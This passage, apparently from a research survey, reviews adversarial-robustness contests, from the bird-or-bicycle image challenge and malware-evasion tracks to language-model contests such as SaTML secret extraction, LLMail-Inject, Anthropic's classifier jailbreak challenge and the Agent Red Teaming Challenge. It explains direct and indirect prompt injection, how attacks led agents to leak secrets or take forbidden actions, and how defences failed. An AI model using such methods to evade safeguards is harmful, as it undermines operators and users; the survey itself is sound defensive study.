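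A defence that got through all this would remain open to attack until someone broke it. The contest had no closing date, and the main prize would go to the first defence that stayed unbroken for 90 days after the organisers opened it to attacks that could win prizes.

### The warm-up and its three attacks

Before inviting attackers, the organisers wanted to test their software and check that somebody could solve the task, at least against attack procedures fixed in advance. The software ran each procedure again for each defence, so the images differed every time. All three procedures sent images to the model and used its outputs, but not its weights.

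The *spatial grid search* used brute force, trying a grid of rotations and shifts on a photograph to find any combination that made the model err.

*SPSA* (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation) changed the pixels within a perturbation limit. An attacker who has the weights can compute the gradient directly, while SPSA estimates it from the outside. Let $s(x)$ be the model's score for the wrong label minus its score for the right one, let $v$ be a random pattern that assigns $+1$ or $-1$ to every pixel, and let $c$ be a small step. The attack queries the model at two points, on either side of the current image, and computes

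$$\hat g=\frac{s(x+cv)-s(x-cv)}{2c}\,v.$$

A single estimate is very rough, but the average over many random patterns is close to the true gradient. The attack then moves the image in that direction and repeats.

The *Boundary attack* needs only the label the model outputs. It moves towards the original photograph along the edge of the region where that label is still wrong. Brunner and colleagues used a refined version in the Adversarial Vision Challenge.

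According to the project's GitHub page, the spatial search and SPSA each used 1,000 images, but the Boundary attack used only 100, probably because it needs so many queries for each image. The page also lists results on "common corruptions", everyday damage such as blur. An early copy of the page on Libraries.io, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, has no column for these results, so the organisers must have added this test after the first entries.

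All the scores are accuracy at 80% coverage. In the warm-up, each model had to return one number per class so that the organisers could rank its answers by confidence. They set a cut-off that left 80% coverage, treated the answers below it as abstentions, and scored the rest. They seem to have set the cut-off on clean pictures, not attacked ones. Two of the Boundary scores are 4.0% and 8.0%, which would be impossible if exactly 80 of 100 attacked images had been scored. If the cut-off was set on clean pictures, a model could abstain on far more than a fifth of the attacked images, and readers cannot tell from a score of 100% how many it answered.

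### The organisers' sham defence

Brown and colleagues expected "uninteresting" defences to do well in the warm-up, and they built their joke defence to prove the point. It wraps an ordinary, undefended classifier in two extra steps:

1. Before the classifier sees the image, add random noise to every pixel, with a standard deviation of 0.05. (If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about 13 steps on the usual scale of 255.)
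2. Replace the classifier's two scores with 1 for the higher and 0 for the lower.

The second step disables SPSA. Suppose the classifier gives a photograph a "bird" score of 0.900. SPSA nudges the pixels one way and the score rises to 0.903, then the other way and it falls to 0.897. The attack uses the difference of 0.006 to choose a direction. After rounding, the score is 1 in both cases and the difference is zero. The unrounded scores still slope towards a mistake, but the attack can't detect the slope.

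The noise disables the Boundary attack, which depends on finding out which side of the boundary each trial image is on. Close to the boundary, the noise makes the model label the same image "bird" on one query and "bicycle" on the next, so the attack cannot follow the boundary.

Neither step helps against the spatial search, which tries every rotation and shift on its grid without using gradients or following the decision boundary. Brown and colleagues remarked that this search cannot be cheated.

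An attacker in the main phase would read the code, delete the rounding step from his own copy, and average the scores over many runs to cancel the noise. SPSA would then work as before, and so would faster attacks that use the weights. He would only have to push the image slightly past the boundary, so that the noise could not move it back across.

### The scoreboard

The last version of the scoreboard lists four models for the bird-or-bicycle task. Two are the organisers' own undefended baselines, both of a standard type called ResNet.

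| Model | Date | Clean | Corruptions | Spatial | SPSA | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet trained on ImageNet | Sept 2018 | 100% | 99.2% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| ResNet trained on extra bird and bicycle pictures | Oct 2018 | 98.8% | 74.6% | 49.5% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| TRADESv2 | Jan 2019 | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| LLR_ADV_TRAIN | Dec 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

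The ImageNet model in the first row made no mistakes on clean pictures and did well on damaged and rotated ones, but SPSA and the Boundary attack fooled it almost every time. An ordinary test therefore reveals little about how well a model resists attacks. The model in the second row also did badly on rotations and shifts, scoring no better than chance, so training on a large and varied collection of images seems to help with those.

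The organisers also ran a practice version with two classes of handwritten digits. One of their baselines used Madry's training method, as did the digit classifier that Gilmer and colleagues had broken by changing only the background. The baseline scored 19.6% against SPSA and 0% against both the spatial search and the Boundary attack. The early copy of the page lists the 19.6% under the undefended model instead, presumably because someone had swapped the two rows.

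TRADESv2 came from Hongyang Zhang of Carnegie Mellon University and Xin Li of Lehigh University. Zhang had helped to develop TRADES, the method that won the Adversarial Vision Challenge. It starts by splitting the errors that a model makes under attack into two groups. Some photographs the model gets wrong even without an attack. Others it labels correctly, but they lie so close to the boundary that a permitted change can push them across. TRADES trains against both at once by minimising

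$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\,L\big(f(x),y\big)+\frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{x'}L\big(f(x),f(x')\big)\Big],$$

where $f(x)$ is the model's output for the photograph $x$, $y$ is the true label, $x'$ is any permitted alteration of $x$, and $L$ measures how far apart two outputs are. The first term rewards correct answers on ordinary photographs. The second penalises the model if its answer changes when someone alters the photograph. The weight $1/\lambda$ sets the balance between them. On CIFAR-10, raising it from 0.1 to 5 increased accuracy under attack from 26.5% to 50.6%, but reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures from 91.3% to 81.7%.

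For birds and bicycles, the developers used a variant that also trained on rotated and shifted pictures. When they looked at the images the Boundary attack had produced, they found that pictures of each class had acquired visible features of the other. They took this as a sign that the model relies on the same features that people do. If the model made mistakes only on such mixed pictures, the main phase would have suited it well, because the judges would have thrown most of them out as ambiguous. But the Boundary attack ends up as close as it can to the photograph it was given, and does not look for ordinary pictures of unusual bicycles that the model gets wrong.

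TRADESv2 still made up to five confident mistakes on the Boundary images, and a single mistake would have broken it in the main phase. The scoreboard also lists it as not open source, so its code would have had to be published for it to enter.

### Local linearisation

Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted the entry that achieved the perfect score. Uesato was the lead author of the work from which the organisers had taken SPSA, one of the attacks. The "LLR" in the entry's name refers to the local linearity regulariser, a method that Qin and several colleagues, mostly at DeepMind, had introduced five months earlier.

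They wanted to reduce the computation needed for *adversarial training*, the method the CAAD winner had used, in which the model faces a fresh attack at every training step. A good attack needs many rounds of gradient computation for each batch of images, which is almost prohibitive on ImageNet. Using fewer rounds saves computation but often produces a model that only looks robust. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) explain in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* that such a model can learn a very uneven response to small changes. The gradient at the original photograph is then a poor guide to what happens a short distance away, so a short attack fails while a longer one still finds the model's mistakes. This is a form of the spoiled gradients that Athalye and colleagues had found in published defences.

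Qin and colleagues reasoned that this can't happen if the response is close to a straight line. Let $\ell(x)$ be the model's loss on a photograph $x$, a number that grows as the model gives less weight to the right label. For a small change $\delta$, the gradient $\nabla\ell(x)$ predicts that the loss will become $\ell(x)+\delta^{T}\nabla\ell(x)$. They measured the largest error in this prediction over all changes within the perturbation limit $\epsilon$:

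$$\gamma(\epsilon,x)=\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\big|\,\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)-\delta^{T}\nabla\ell(x)\,\big|.$$

The actual change in the loss is the predicted change plus the error in the prediction, so it can never be larger than the two sizes added together:

$$|\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)|\;\le\;|\delta^{T}\nabla\ell(x)|+\gamma(\epsilon,x).$$

If both terms on the right are small, no permitted change can raise the loss by much, and the attacker has little to work with. The method therefore adds both to the quantity that training minimises:

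$$\ell(x)+\lambda\,\gamma(\epsilon,x)+\mu\,|\delta_*^{T}\nabla\ell(x)|,$$

where $\delta_*$ is the change for which the straight-line prediction is worst, and $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are weights that the developers choose.

The inequality is exact, but it does not prove that a trained model is safe, because the developers have to search for $\delta_*$ and may miss the worst case. However, a much shorter search is enough for training. They report that their ImageNet model trained five times faster than one with standard adversarial training.

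They also checked that the idea matched what happens in ordinary adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, $\gamma$ was around 10 for models trained against attacks of one or two rounds, and around 0.1 for models trained against attacks of four or more. Stronger training attacks therefore seem to make the model's response more linear, even when that isn't an explicit goal of the training.

The results held up fairly well under stronger white-box attacks. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8 steps per pixel, moving from a strong attack to a very strong one reduced the new method's accuracy from 55.0% to 52.8%, compared with a drop from 55.3% to 49.8% for a conventionally trained model. On ImageNet, with a limit of 4 steps, its accuracy was 47%, a record at the time.

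### How much a perfect score was worth

These figures are far below the 100% that LLR_ADV_TRAIN scored in the warm-up. Several differences probably explain the gap. CIFAR-10 has ten classes and ImageNet has 1,000, while the contest had only two, which look nothing alike. The model could abstain in the contest but not in the other tests. The warm-up attacks could not use the model's weights, whereas Qin and colleagues attacked their own models with full access.

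With so few images, a model can also score well by luck. Suppose the Boundary attack fools a model on one photograph in 200. The chance that it fails on all 100 photographs is $0.995^{100}$, or about 61%, so the model would probably get a perfect score. An attacker in the main phase could run the same attack on a few hundred photographs and submit one that worked.

A bigger problem is that the sham defence might have come close to the top of this scoreboard, and no one could have told it from a serious entry by the scores alone. The undefended ImageNet model already scored 99.2% on corruptions and 92.2% on the spatial search, and its only serious failures were against the two attacks that the sham stops. With the sham's two extra steps added, it might have scored within about ten points of TRADESv2 in every column. It would probably have lost some points on rotations, because rounding a model's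 scores hides which answers are least certain, and those are the ones it should abstain on.

The two leading entries were probably serious defences. Their developers had published the underlying methods and tested them against white-box attacks, which rounding and noise would not have stopped. But those tests took place outside the warm-up and covered only small changes to known photographs. Both methods train a model to give consistent answers for images close to its training pictures. This gives little indication of how the entries would handle a new photograph of an oddly shaped bicycle or a computer-generated bird in a strange pose, either of which attackers could have submitted in the main phase.

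The warm-up was more useful for ruling defences out, because any model that its three fixed attacks could fool would also have failed in the main phase, where attackers could use those attacks and many others. The undefended baselines failed the warm-up, and TRADESv2 narrowly failed it too.

### Where the public record stops

Brown and colleagues said the main phase would begin once the research community could "conclusively" beat the fixed attacks. They did not say what would count as conclusive, or how soon the launch would follow. TRADESv2 came close four months after the announcement, and the perfect score came eleven months after that.

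In April 2020 the organisers added a notice to the project's page saying that Qin's team had claimed to solve the warm-up. The organisers said they were verifying the submission with their advisory board and preparing to launch the full contest. Ecosyste.ms' *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, a catalogue entry with a copy of the page, preserves the date of the notice and records the last change to the code, on 17 September 2020.

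By 2024, when that copy was made, the project was under the name of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, but some links on the page still led to Google's account. A later listing, Good First Issue's *openphilanthropy/unrestricted-adversarial-examples*, gives the same date for the last change. Its maintainers last updated the listing in December 2025.

The organisers do not appear to have announced whether the verification succeeded or publicly explained why the main phase did not follow. The page still invites teams to submit defences for the warm-up.

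## Who decides whether an attack is valid when any input is allowed?

The organisers of the bird-or-bicycle contest wrote detailed rules for judging attackers' pictures, but the contest never reached the stage at which people would have judged them. Because the pictures had no original label to reuse, people would have had to decide what each one showed before anyone could say that a model had got it wrong.

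Organisers may wrongly count an invalid input as a defence's failure, or miss a real failure by rejecting a valid input.

### Three judges who must all be certain

Brown and colleagues planned to show every submitted picture to at least three judges, who would work through these steps:

1. Does the picture contain a bird, or any depiction of one, such as a toy or a cartoon? The judge answers "definitely yes", "not sure, but probably yes", "not sure, but probably no" or "definitely no".
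2. The judge answers the same question about a bicycle.
3. If one object is definitely absent and the other may be present, the judge marks the pixels of the largest bird or bicycle.
4. The judge says whether that object is complete, whether anything covers part of it, and whether it is real. Paintings, sculptures and toys fail, but a photorealistic computer rendering passes.

A picture counted only if every judge chose "definitely yes" for one object and "definitely no" for the other. The object also had to fill at least half the picture and pass every check in step 4. Judges could choose a "definitely" answer only if they were confident that no other judge would guess the opposite.

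Such a strict rule rejects many good pictures. Suppose that each of three judges independently doubts a valid picture 5% of the time. The chance that at least one of them doubts it is

$$1-0.95^3\approx 14.3\%.$$

A majority vote of the three judges would reject only 0.7% of valid pictures. But if each judge also wrongly accepts 5% of invalid pictures, a majority vote would let through about 1 in 138 of them, while requiring unanimity would let through only 1 in 8,000. Wrong acceptances mattered more to the contest than wrong rejections, because a single one would eliminate a defence. An attacker whose valid picture was rejected could submit a similar one, and if the judges' doubts were independent, the unanimous rule would reject both only 2% of the time.

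Even a 1 in 8,000 chance of accepting an invalid picture matters over a long contest. A team could submit 10 attacks a day, or 900 during the 90 days that a defence had to survive. If all 900 were invalid pictures that the model "got wrong", the judges would have about an 11% chance of accepting at least one. The organisers therefore let defenders appeal to a review board, which could ask more judges or decide for itself. Attackers could appeal only in exceptional cases. Before awarding the main prize, the board would also check that every picture the judges had rejected was invalid.

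This arithmetic assumes independence, which may not hold. Attackers look for strange pictures because models get those wrong, and people probably hesitate over the same ones. If so, resubmitting a similar picture would not help. In the worst case, a defence could win because all its real mistakes were on pictures that made at least one judge hesitate.

The rules also narrowed what "any input" meant. A bicycle partly hidden by a lamp post would not have counted, even though anyone would recognise it. The rule that the object must fill half the picture is also odd, because a bicycle seen from the side is mostly gaps. Few complete bicycles would qualify if judges marked only the frame, wheels and handlebars, so the organisers presumably meant them to include the gaps. A winning defence would have been shown to work only on large, complete, unobstructed objects, which is less than the contest's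 stated aim.

### Similarity scores followed by human graders

A 2021 contest on ImageNet photographs used automatic scoring to narrow the field and human graders to pick the winner. As Chen, Mao and colleagues (2021), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition*, explain, it ranked only attacks and accepted no defences. The organisers picked the target models and did not tell entrants which they were. In each of the first two rounds, entrants altered 5,000 supplied photographs, and the organisers calculated

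$$S=100\times A\times\sqrt{1-\frac{\min(\text{FID},200)}{200}}\times\sqrt{1-2(L-0.2)}.$$

Here $A$ is the attack success rate, the share of the altered photographs that the target models got wrong. The other two factors measure how much the photographs were changed.

FID (Fréchet Inception distance) compares two whole collections of images. A standard neural network turns each image into a list of numbers. If $m$ and $C$ are the mean and covariance of those lists for the original photographs, and $\hat m$ and $\hat C$ are the same for the altered ones, then

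$$\text{FID}=\lVert m-\hat m\rVert^2+\operatorname{Tr}\!\big(C+\hat C-2(C\hat C)^{1/2}\big).$$

LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares each altered photograph with its original. At each of several layers in a network, it measures the distance between the responses to the two images and averages it over all positions. It then adds up the averages from those layers. $L$ is the LPIPS value clipped to the range 0.2 to 0.7.

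For an entry with a success rate of 80%, an FID of 38 and an LPIPS of 0.38, the two square roots are 0.9 and 0.8, so the score is $100\times0.8\times0.9\times0.8=57.6$. If the entrant makes gentler changes that lower LPIPS to 0.2 but succeed only 70% of the time, the score rises to 63, assuming FID stays the same.

Neither measure depends on what a picture shows. Recolouring a bird may raise LPIPS a lot even though the picture still shows a bird, and a small change to a dog's ears might turn one breed into another. An LPIPS of 0.7 or more reduces the whole score to zero. Chen and colleagues included LPIPS mainly to stop entrants from submitting pictures they had found online. That made sense for a contest about altering photographs, but it ruled out the new pictures that the bird-or-bicycle organisers had invited.

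For the final, teams handed over their programs and the organisers ran them on 5,000 unseen photographs. Five people compared each successful picture with its original. If a majority thought that the content had changed, the picture earned nothing. Otherwise it earned its average quality grade divided by 5, so a perfect total would have been 5,000. (The organisers list grade 1 as the best and 5 as the worst, but the scale must have run the other way for this to make sense.)

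| Team | Success rate, round 2 | Automatic score, round 2 | Final score from human grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvRandom | 82.8% | 74.9 | 2,210 |
| GoodAdv | 76.0% | 57.3 | 2,114 |
| DemiguiseWoo | 76.6% | 63.3 | 1,861 |
| Advers | 80.0% | 66.3 | 1,816 |
| fangzheng00 | 80.0% | 56.4 | 1,805 |

The graders' scores changed the ranking. In the final, Advers succeeded on 95.5% of the photographs but came fourth, because its successful pictures averaged only about 1.9 out of 5 for quality, compared with 2.85 for the winner. Chen and colleagues attribute GoodAdv's second place to the good appearance of its pictures, but the winners reported an average quality of 2.3 for the runner-up. If that figure is GoodAdv's, it must have succeeded on about 92% of the photographs, and its success rate helped it more than the appearance of its pictures did.

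*Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes* (Liu, Zhang and Zhang, 2022) describes the winning method, which looks for the smallest pixel change that will work on each photograph. The team built attacks against some of its own models and tested them on others, raising the perturbation limit until the test models gave the true label very little weight. The limits ran from 4 to 64 steps in the contest. The Advers team had tried several kinds of attack and settled on pixel changes because these got higher automatic scores. The scoring therefore seems to have led entrants back to the attacks that the contest was meant to go beyond.

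### What careful human checks found

Much of the research on unrestricted attacks requires that people not notice the picture has been altered, which the bird-or-bicycle contest did not require. Researchers have often claimed to meet this requirement with little evidence. In *How Real Is Real?*, Fazlija, Orlov and colleagues (2024) found that few papers tested it on people and that none had statistically significant results. They proposed a standard procedure, called SCOOTER, and later used it in a full study. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), which reports that study, adds that many papers did not assess image quality, while others relied on automatic measures. Those that used human raters typically left out basics such as a planned sample size or checks that the raters were paying attention.

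In the full study, 346 people each rated 50 untouched photographs and 50 attacked ones on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). They first had to pass a colour-vision test and pick out the altered picture in at least five of six pairs. Six more items checked whether they were paying attention.

To count an attack as unnoticeable, Fazlija and colleagues required evidence that the average ratings of real and attacked pictures differed by no more than 0.2 points. An ordinary significance test would have been unsuitable because failing to find a difference does not show that there is none, and any attack could pass if the study were small enough. None of the six attacks came close to meeting the 0.2-point requirement.

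| Attack | Success against the model | Gap between real and attacked ratings | Combined automatic quality score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 8.1% | 1.11 | 17 |
| ACA | 42.8% | 1.87 | 11 |
| SemanticAdv | 14.2% | 1.98 | 21 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | 2.39 | 21 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | 2.59 | 19 |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.2% | 2.72 | 31 |

The automatic scores nearly reverse the human ranking. Natural Color Fool, which recolours parts of a picture, was the easiest attack for people to spot but got the best automatic score. It also did best on a measure closely related to FID. The researchers tested 15 measures that compare each picture with its original, including LPIPS, and none reliably matched the human ratings. This casts doubt on the first two rounds of the 2021 contest, where similar measures decided much of the score.

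OpenAI's GPT-4o was also tried as a cheaper judge, at about $5 per attack instead of $293. It flagged roughly nine in ten pictures from four of the attacks, but only 61% from ACA and 29% from AdvPP.

The study may make the attacks look somewhat worse than they are. The target model was adversarially trained, which probably forced attackers to make larger changes, and the entry test removed people who were poor at spotting alterations. But relaxing that test for one attack hardly changed the result, and the gaps are several times the allowed 0.2.

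For a contest that allows any input, it matters more that the raters judged whether the pictures looked altered but never said what was in them. An obviously recoloured bird is still a bird, so a model that calls it a bicycle is wrong. ACA's pictures, by contrast, only vaguely resemble the originals and often show the main object in an abstract form, so some may no longer deserve their original label even if they look unaltered.

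### Running the file

With malware, organisers can check whether an attack is valid by running the file and seeing what it does. The Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition (MLSEC) did this in its contests on malware detectors. According to Elastic's *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition*, contestants in 2019 received the code and parameters of three detectors. They had to alter fifty malicious files so that the detectors missed them but the files kept their original function.

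The organisers added a track for defenders in 2020 (CUJO AI, *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes*). Quiring, Pirch and colleagues, who won that track, describe its rules in *Against All Odds* (2020). A defence had to catch at least 90% of ordinary malware, raise false alarms on at most 1% of harmless files, and answer within five seconds. Attackers saw only its yes-or-no answers. They could change a file however they liked as long as it stayed under 2 MiB and still worked. According to Microsoft's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Invites Researchers to Defend and Attack* (2020), the organisers would run the final files in a sandbox, an isolated system where malware can do no harm, to check that they still worked.

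Requiring a file to behave as it did before allows much larger changes than a similarity score would. An attacker can, for example, copy long stretches of text from harmless programs into parts of the file that the computer never executes. This greatly changes the input to a detector that reads the whole file, without changing what the file does.

Running the files gave the organisers information that the defenders lacked. Quiring and colleagues decided against running suspicious files themselves because of the five-second limit, so they had to predict from a file's contents the behaviour that the organisers could observe directly. In an image contest, the judges look at the same picture that the model classifies.

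A sandbox test can still give the wrong result. Some malware stays inactive when it detects a sandbox, so organisers might reject a file that works on a victim's computer. They might also accept a file that starts normally but has lost a harmful function the test never triggered. Running the input also works only for tasks where its behaviour decides the label. Microsoft's *Attack AI Systems in Machine Learning Evasion Competition* (2021) says the 2021 contest had a second track on phishing. A phishing page has to look convincing to a person as well as load correctly. Later contests on software agents could often use a program to check whether an agent had taken a forbidden action, though some used language models as judges.

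### When the attacker supplies the label

A film review can't be run like a program to check whether it is favourable. In the 2017 contest "Build It, Break It, The Language Edition", the attackers decided the correct labels themselves. *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems* (Ettinger, Rao and colleagues, 2017) describes how "builders" made systems that sorted sentences from film reviews into positive and negative. "Breakers" took a supplied sentence, changed it slightly, and labelled the new version. A pair of sentences broke a system if the system got one right and the other wrong. Four teams of breakers faced six systems, and between 24% and 29% of the pairs broke each system.

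Afterwards, the organisers found some of the breakers' labels questionable. They had provided labels from paid online workers for comparison, but had not required anyone outside the teams to confirm the breakers' answers. They recommended requiring this check in future contests, perhaps only for disputed sentences to save money.

In one example from Ettinger and colleagues, the original review calls a film a "bizarre (and sometimes repulsive) exercise" that is "a little too willing" to indulge its own weirdness. The breakers changed this to "just willing enough" and labelled the new sentence positive. All six systems classified it as negative, and Ettinger and colleagues concluded that none of them could handle the phrase. But many readers would also take the new sentence as negative. If they are right, all six systems were marked wrong for a correct answer.

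Later projects often use a procedure called dynamic adversarial data collection, which includes an outside check. A person writes inputs for a live model, and when the model appears to answer one incorrectly, other people check the label before the input counts. As models improve, writers try again with the newer ones.

Checking labels becomes more important as models improve, because labelling errors make up a larger share of their apparent mistakes. Suppose writers produce 1,000 sentences and mislabel 3% of them. A model that is truly wrong 10% of the time will appear to make about 124 mistakes, of which 27 (22%) are the writers' errors. A model that is wrong 1% of the time will appear to make about 39, of which 30 (75%) are the writers' errors. All of a perfect model's apparent mistakes would be labelling errors, and in a contest like bird-or-bicycle, one would be enough to eliminate it.

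## What have public contests on language models and agents found?

A language model is a program that reads text and writes a reply. Contests that target one are unrestricted because attackers may send any text, and it does not have to resemble an original message. Nobody has to decide whether the message is a valid example, as the bird-or-bicycle judges would have had to do with pictures. An attack succeeds if it makes the model break a rule.

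The rule is usually in the *system prompt*, the instructions that the operator places before every conversation. An organiser might put a password there and tell the model to keep it secret, or make the model an *agent* by giving it tools, such as one that sends emails, and forbid certain uses of them. A program can then check whether the model revealed the secret or took a forbidden action, much as the malware contests checked files by running them.

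Attackers use prompt injection, which means putting their own instructions into what the model reads. In direct injection, they send the instructions to the model themselves. In indirect injection, they plant the instructions in an email, web page or file that an agent will read while working for someone else. They then control only part of the model's input, but they can put anything in that part.

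Participants entered their own defences in only two of the contests described here, one in 2024 and one in 2026. In the others, attackers faced either defences that the organisers had chosen or commercial models as the vendors supplied them.

### Entered defences: the SaTML contest of 2024

The closest relative of the bird-or-bicycle contest took place in 2024 at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition*, describe how some teams tried to protect a secret of six letters and digits while others tried to extract it. The secret was in the system prompt of either GPT-3.5, from OpenAI, or Llama-2, from Meta. A defence could have three parts, each at most 512 characters long:

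- further instructions in the system prompt
- a small Python program that edited or blocked the model's replies
- instructions for a second call to a language model, which could also edit or block them

The organisers tested each defence on questions from two standard knowledge tests and tried it out in conversation, instead of using the bird-or-bicycle contest's 80% coverage rule. Of 72 defences from 39 teams, 44 passed.

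Attackers had black-box access and could first practise on every defence as much as they liked, with random secrets in place of the real one. In the scored stage, the secret was fixed, teams lost points for each extra chat, and each team had ten guesses at each secret. The best defence was the one that the fewest teams broke.

Attackers broke all 44 defences at least once. They got the secret in only 5,461 of 137,063 chats (4.0%), but a team that failed could try again. The records contain 1,186 pairings of an attacking team with a defence, and in 610 of them (51%) the team extracted a secret at least once, counting practice. On average, about 14 teams broke each defence.

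The task was about as easy for defenders as the organisers could have made it. Each defender's program was given the exact string it had to keep out of the replies, whereas a company that wants its model to protect customers' data cannot list every sentence that would reveal it. But 512 characters is very little room for a program, and both models are now old, so the contest is better evidence against short filters and instructions than against defences in general.

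All three winning teams put decoy secrets in the system prompt so that attackers would extract the wrong string. Debenedetti and colleagues call this a workaround because it makes a leak less useful to the attacker without making the model better at keeping secrets. The decoys resemble the sham defence in the bird-or-bicycle warm-up, except that the attackers here were people who could adapt. Many attackers correctly guessed that other teams had thought of the same tricks as they had.

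### LLMail-Inject: 40 levels from the same few parts

Microsoft and several partners ran LLMail-Inject between December 2024 and April 2025. Participants could only attack, and the organisers supplied the defences. The target was a simulated email assistant, and an attacker could send its user one email per attempt. The attempt succeeded if the assistant then sent a particular message to a particular address without the user asking it to.

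In *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025), the organisers built 40 levels by combining four scenarios, five defences and two models (Microsoft's Phi-3-medium and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini). In the two simpler scenarios, the assistant always read the attacker's email, along with either one or nine others. In the third, it searched the mailbox for a topic, so the attacker first had to get the email into the search results. The fourth also required the attacker to obtain a confidential figure from another email.

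Attackers knew in general how each defence worked, but not the system prompt or the exact name of the email tool. They could not read the assistant's replies, but after each attempt they learned whether the assistant had found the email, whether the defence had missed it, and whether the assistant had used the tool correctly. Failed attempts carried no penalty. The winner, a one-person team, told the organisers that he would have liked to see the replies, because a real attacker would test on his own account first (Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)*). He and the runners-up each solved 36 of the 40 levels.

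Abdelnabi and colleagues compared the defences by the share of teams that eventually solved a level, out of those that attempted it. They preferred this to the share of emails that succeeded, because a team might send hundreds of failed emails while learning on one level and then solve the next with its first email. They also counted how many emails each team sent before its first success.

| Defence | How it works | Teams that solved the fourth scenario (GPT-4o-mini) | Average emails before first success (all scenarios) |
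|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | A separate program flags emails that look like attacks | 60.0% | 89 |
| Spotlighting | Marks the emails as data and tells the model not to obey them | 52.9% | not given |
| TaskTracker | Looks for a change in the model's internal activity after it reads the emails | 44.0% | 159 |
| Language-model judge | Asks a language model whether the email is an attack | 31.8% | 506 |
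| All together | The attack must get past every defence | 16.6% | not given |

The last column overstates how well the attackers did, because it leaves out teams that never succeeded. The spread around the averages is also very large. For the language-model judge, the standard deviation was 948 emails, nearly twice the mean.

The first phase drew 370,724 emails, and about 3,000 of them (0.8%) did everything required. Defences detected another 21,400 that would otherwise have worked, so detection stopped about 88% of the emails that would have succeeded without it. Emails that persuaded the assistant were also easier to detect, so attackers had to give up some persuasiveness to avoid detection. The assistant used the email tool in response to 19% of the detected emails but only 4% of the undetected ones.

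For the second phase, the organisers reused the two simpler scenarios, improved every detector and added a list that blocked earlier successful emails and close paraphrases of them. Participants sent another 90,916 emails, and none got past the combined defences on GPT-4o-mini. This is one of the few times a defence has gone unbroken in any of these contests, but the organisers made so many changes at once that nobody can tell which was responsible. They had set the original detectors to raise false alarms on fewer than 5% of harmless test emails, so the defences did not succeed just by blocking everything.

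Abdelnabi and colleagues later replayed the collected attacks on other models. Meta's SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, had failed on less than 5% of attacks in older test collections, but it failed on 32% of the replayed attacks. OpenAI's GPT-5 had failed on at most 0.2% of attacks in earlier tests of agents, but it failed on 22.8% of the replayed ones. The older collections mostly contain a few hundred to a thousand attacks built from templates, and a model can do well on those without being able to withstand people who adapt their attacks.

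### Other defences that organisers put to the test

For about a week in February 2025, the AI company Anthropic invited the public to attack its *constitutional classifiers*. These are separate models that screen what users send to Claude, Anthropic's language model, and what Claude writes back. Anthropic had trained them on examples generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. Participants had to get answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical weapons. By Anthropic's account, 339 people took part and held more than 300,000 chats. Four of them got answers to all eight questions, one by using the same method each time.

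In this contest, a vendor tested its model and filters together, as a customer would use them. Success also required much more than in LLMail-Inject. A participant who got seven of the eight answers had shown that the classifiers could be bypassed, but was not counted among the four who got all eight.

Two security companies, HackerOne and Hack The Box, ran a ten-day contest in September 2025 with 11 challenges of increasing difficulty. Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025), in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*, report that 217 of the 504 people who registered were active. About 98% of them solved the introductory challenge, but only about 34% solved the last one, which had several layers of defence. Challenges that required the player to change what the model wrote had a success rate of about 82.5%, compared with 74.6% for those that required extracting protected data. That gap is small,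 and the challenges differed in other ways, so it is weak evidence of which kind of attack is easier in general.

The human contest in *The Attacker Moves Second* used five defences and ten models, and there too the organisers had picked the defences.

### The Agent Red Teaming Challenge

The largest of these contests was the Agent Red Teaming Challenge, which the security company Gray Swan AI ran with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Contestants attacked vendors' models to find weaknesses, a practice called red teaming. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times.

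The organisers wrote 44 scenarios, each with an agent, simulated tools, a policy and a specific way to violate it. In one, a medical assistant must not show a user another patient's records. Participants could attack directly or indirectly, and saw the agent's reply at once. They didn't know which company's model they were attacking. An AI judge first decided whether the agent had broken its policy, and participants could appeal to human experts at the institute.

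Every model violated its policy on every target behaviour. Indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1% of user sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks. The difference was greatest for forbidden actions, at 36.8% against 4.2%. This is a particular problem for agents, because much of the material they process comes from third parties.

After the contest, Zou and colleagues selected about 4,700 successful attacks, taking at most five for each pairing of model and behaviour. The maximum for 22 models and 44 behaviours was 4,840, so nearly every pairing must have supplied five. They then replayed the attacks on 19 models. One attack per behaviour produced policy violations on 20% to 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model. Ten attacks per behaviour raised the rate to nearly 100% for most models, and 100 attacks did so for nearly all of them.

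The replay figures describe an attacker who starts with a library of proven attacks. Every attack in the replay had already worked against some model, and a stricter judge had filtered out the doubtful ones. The figures don't show that a newcomer could break a commercial agent in ten tries, though people sometimes quote them that way. In the live contest, about one in 29 attempts succeeded. A library of proven attacks would also be useful against new models, since two of the 19 models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini, had not been in the contest and also failed.

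### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

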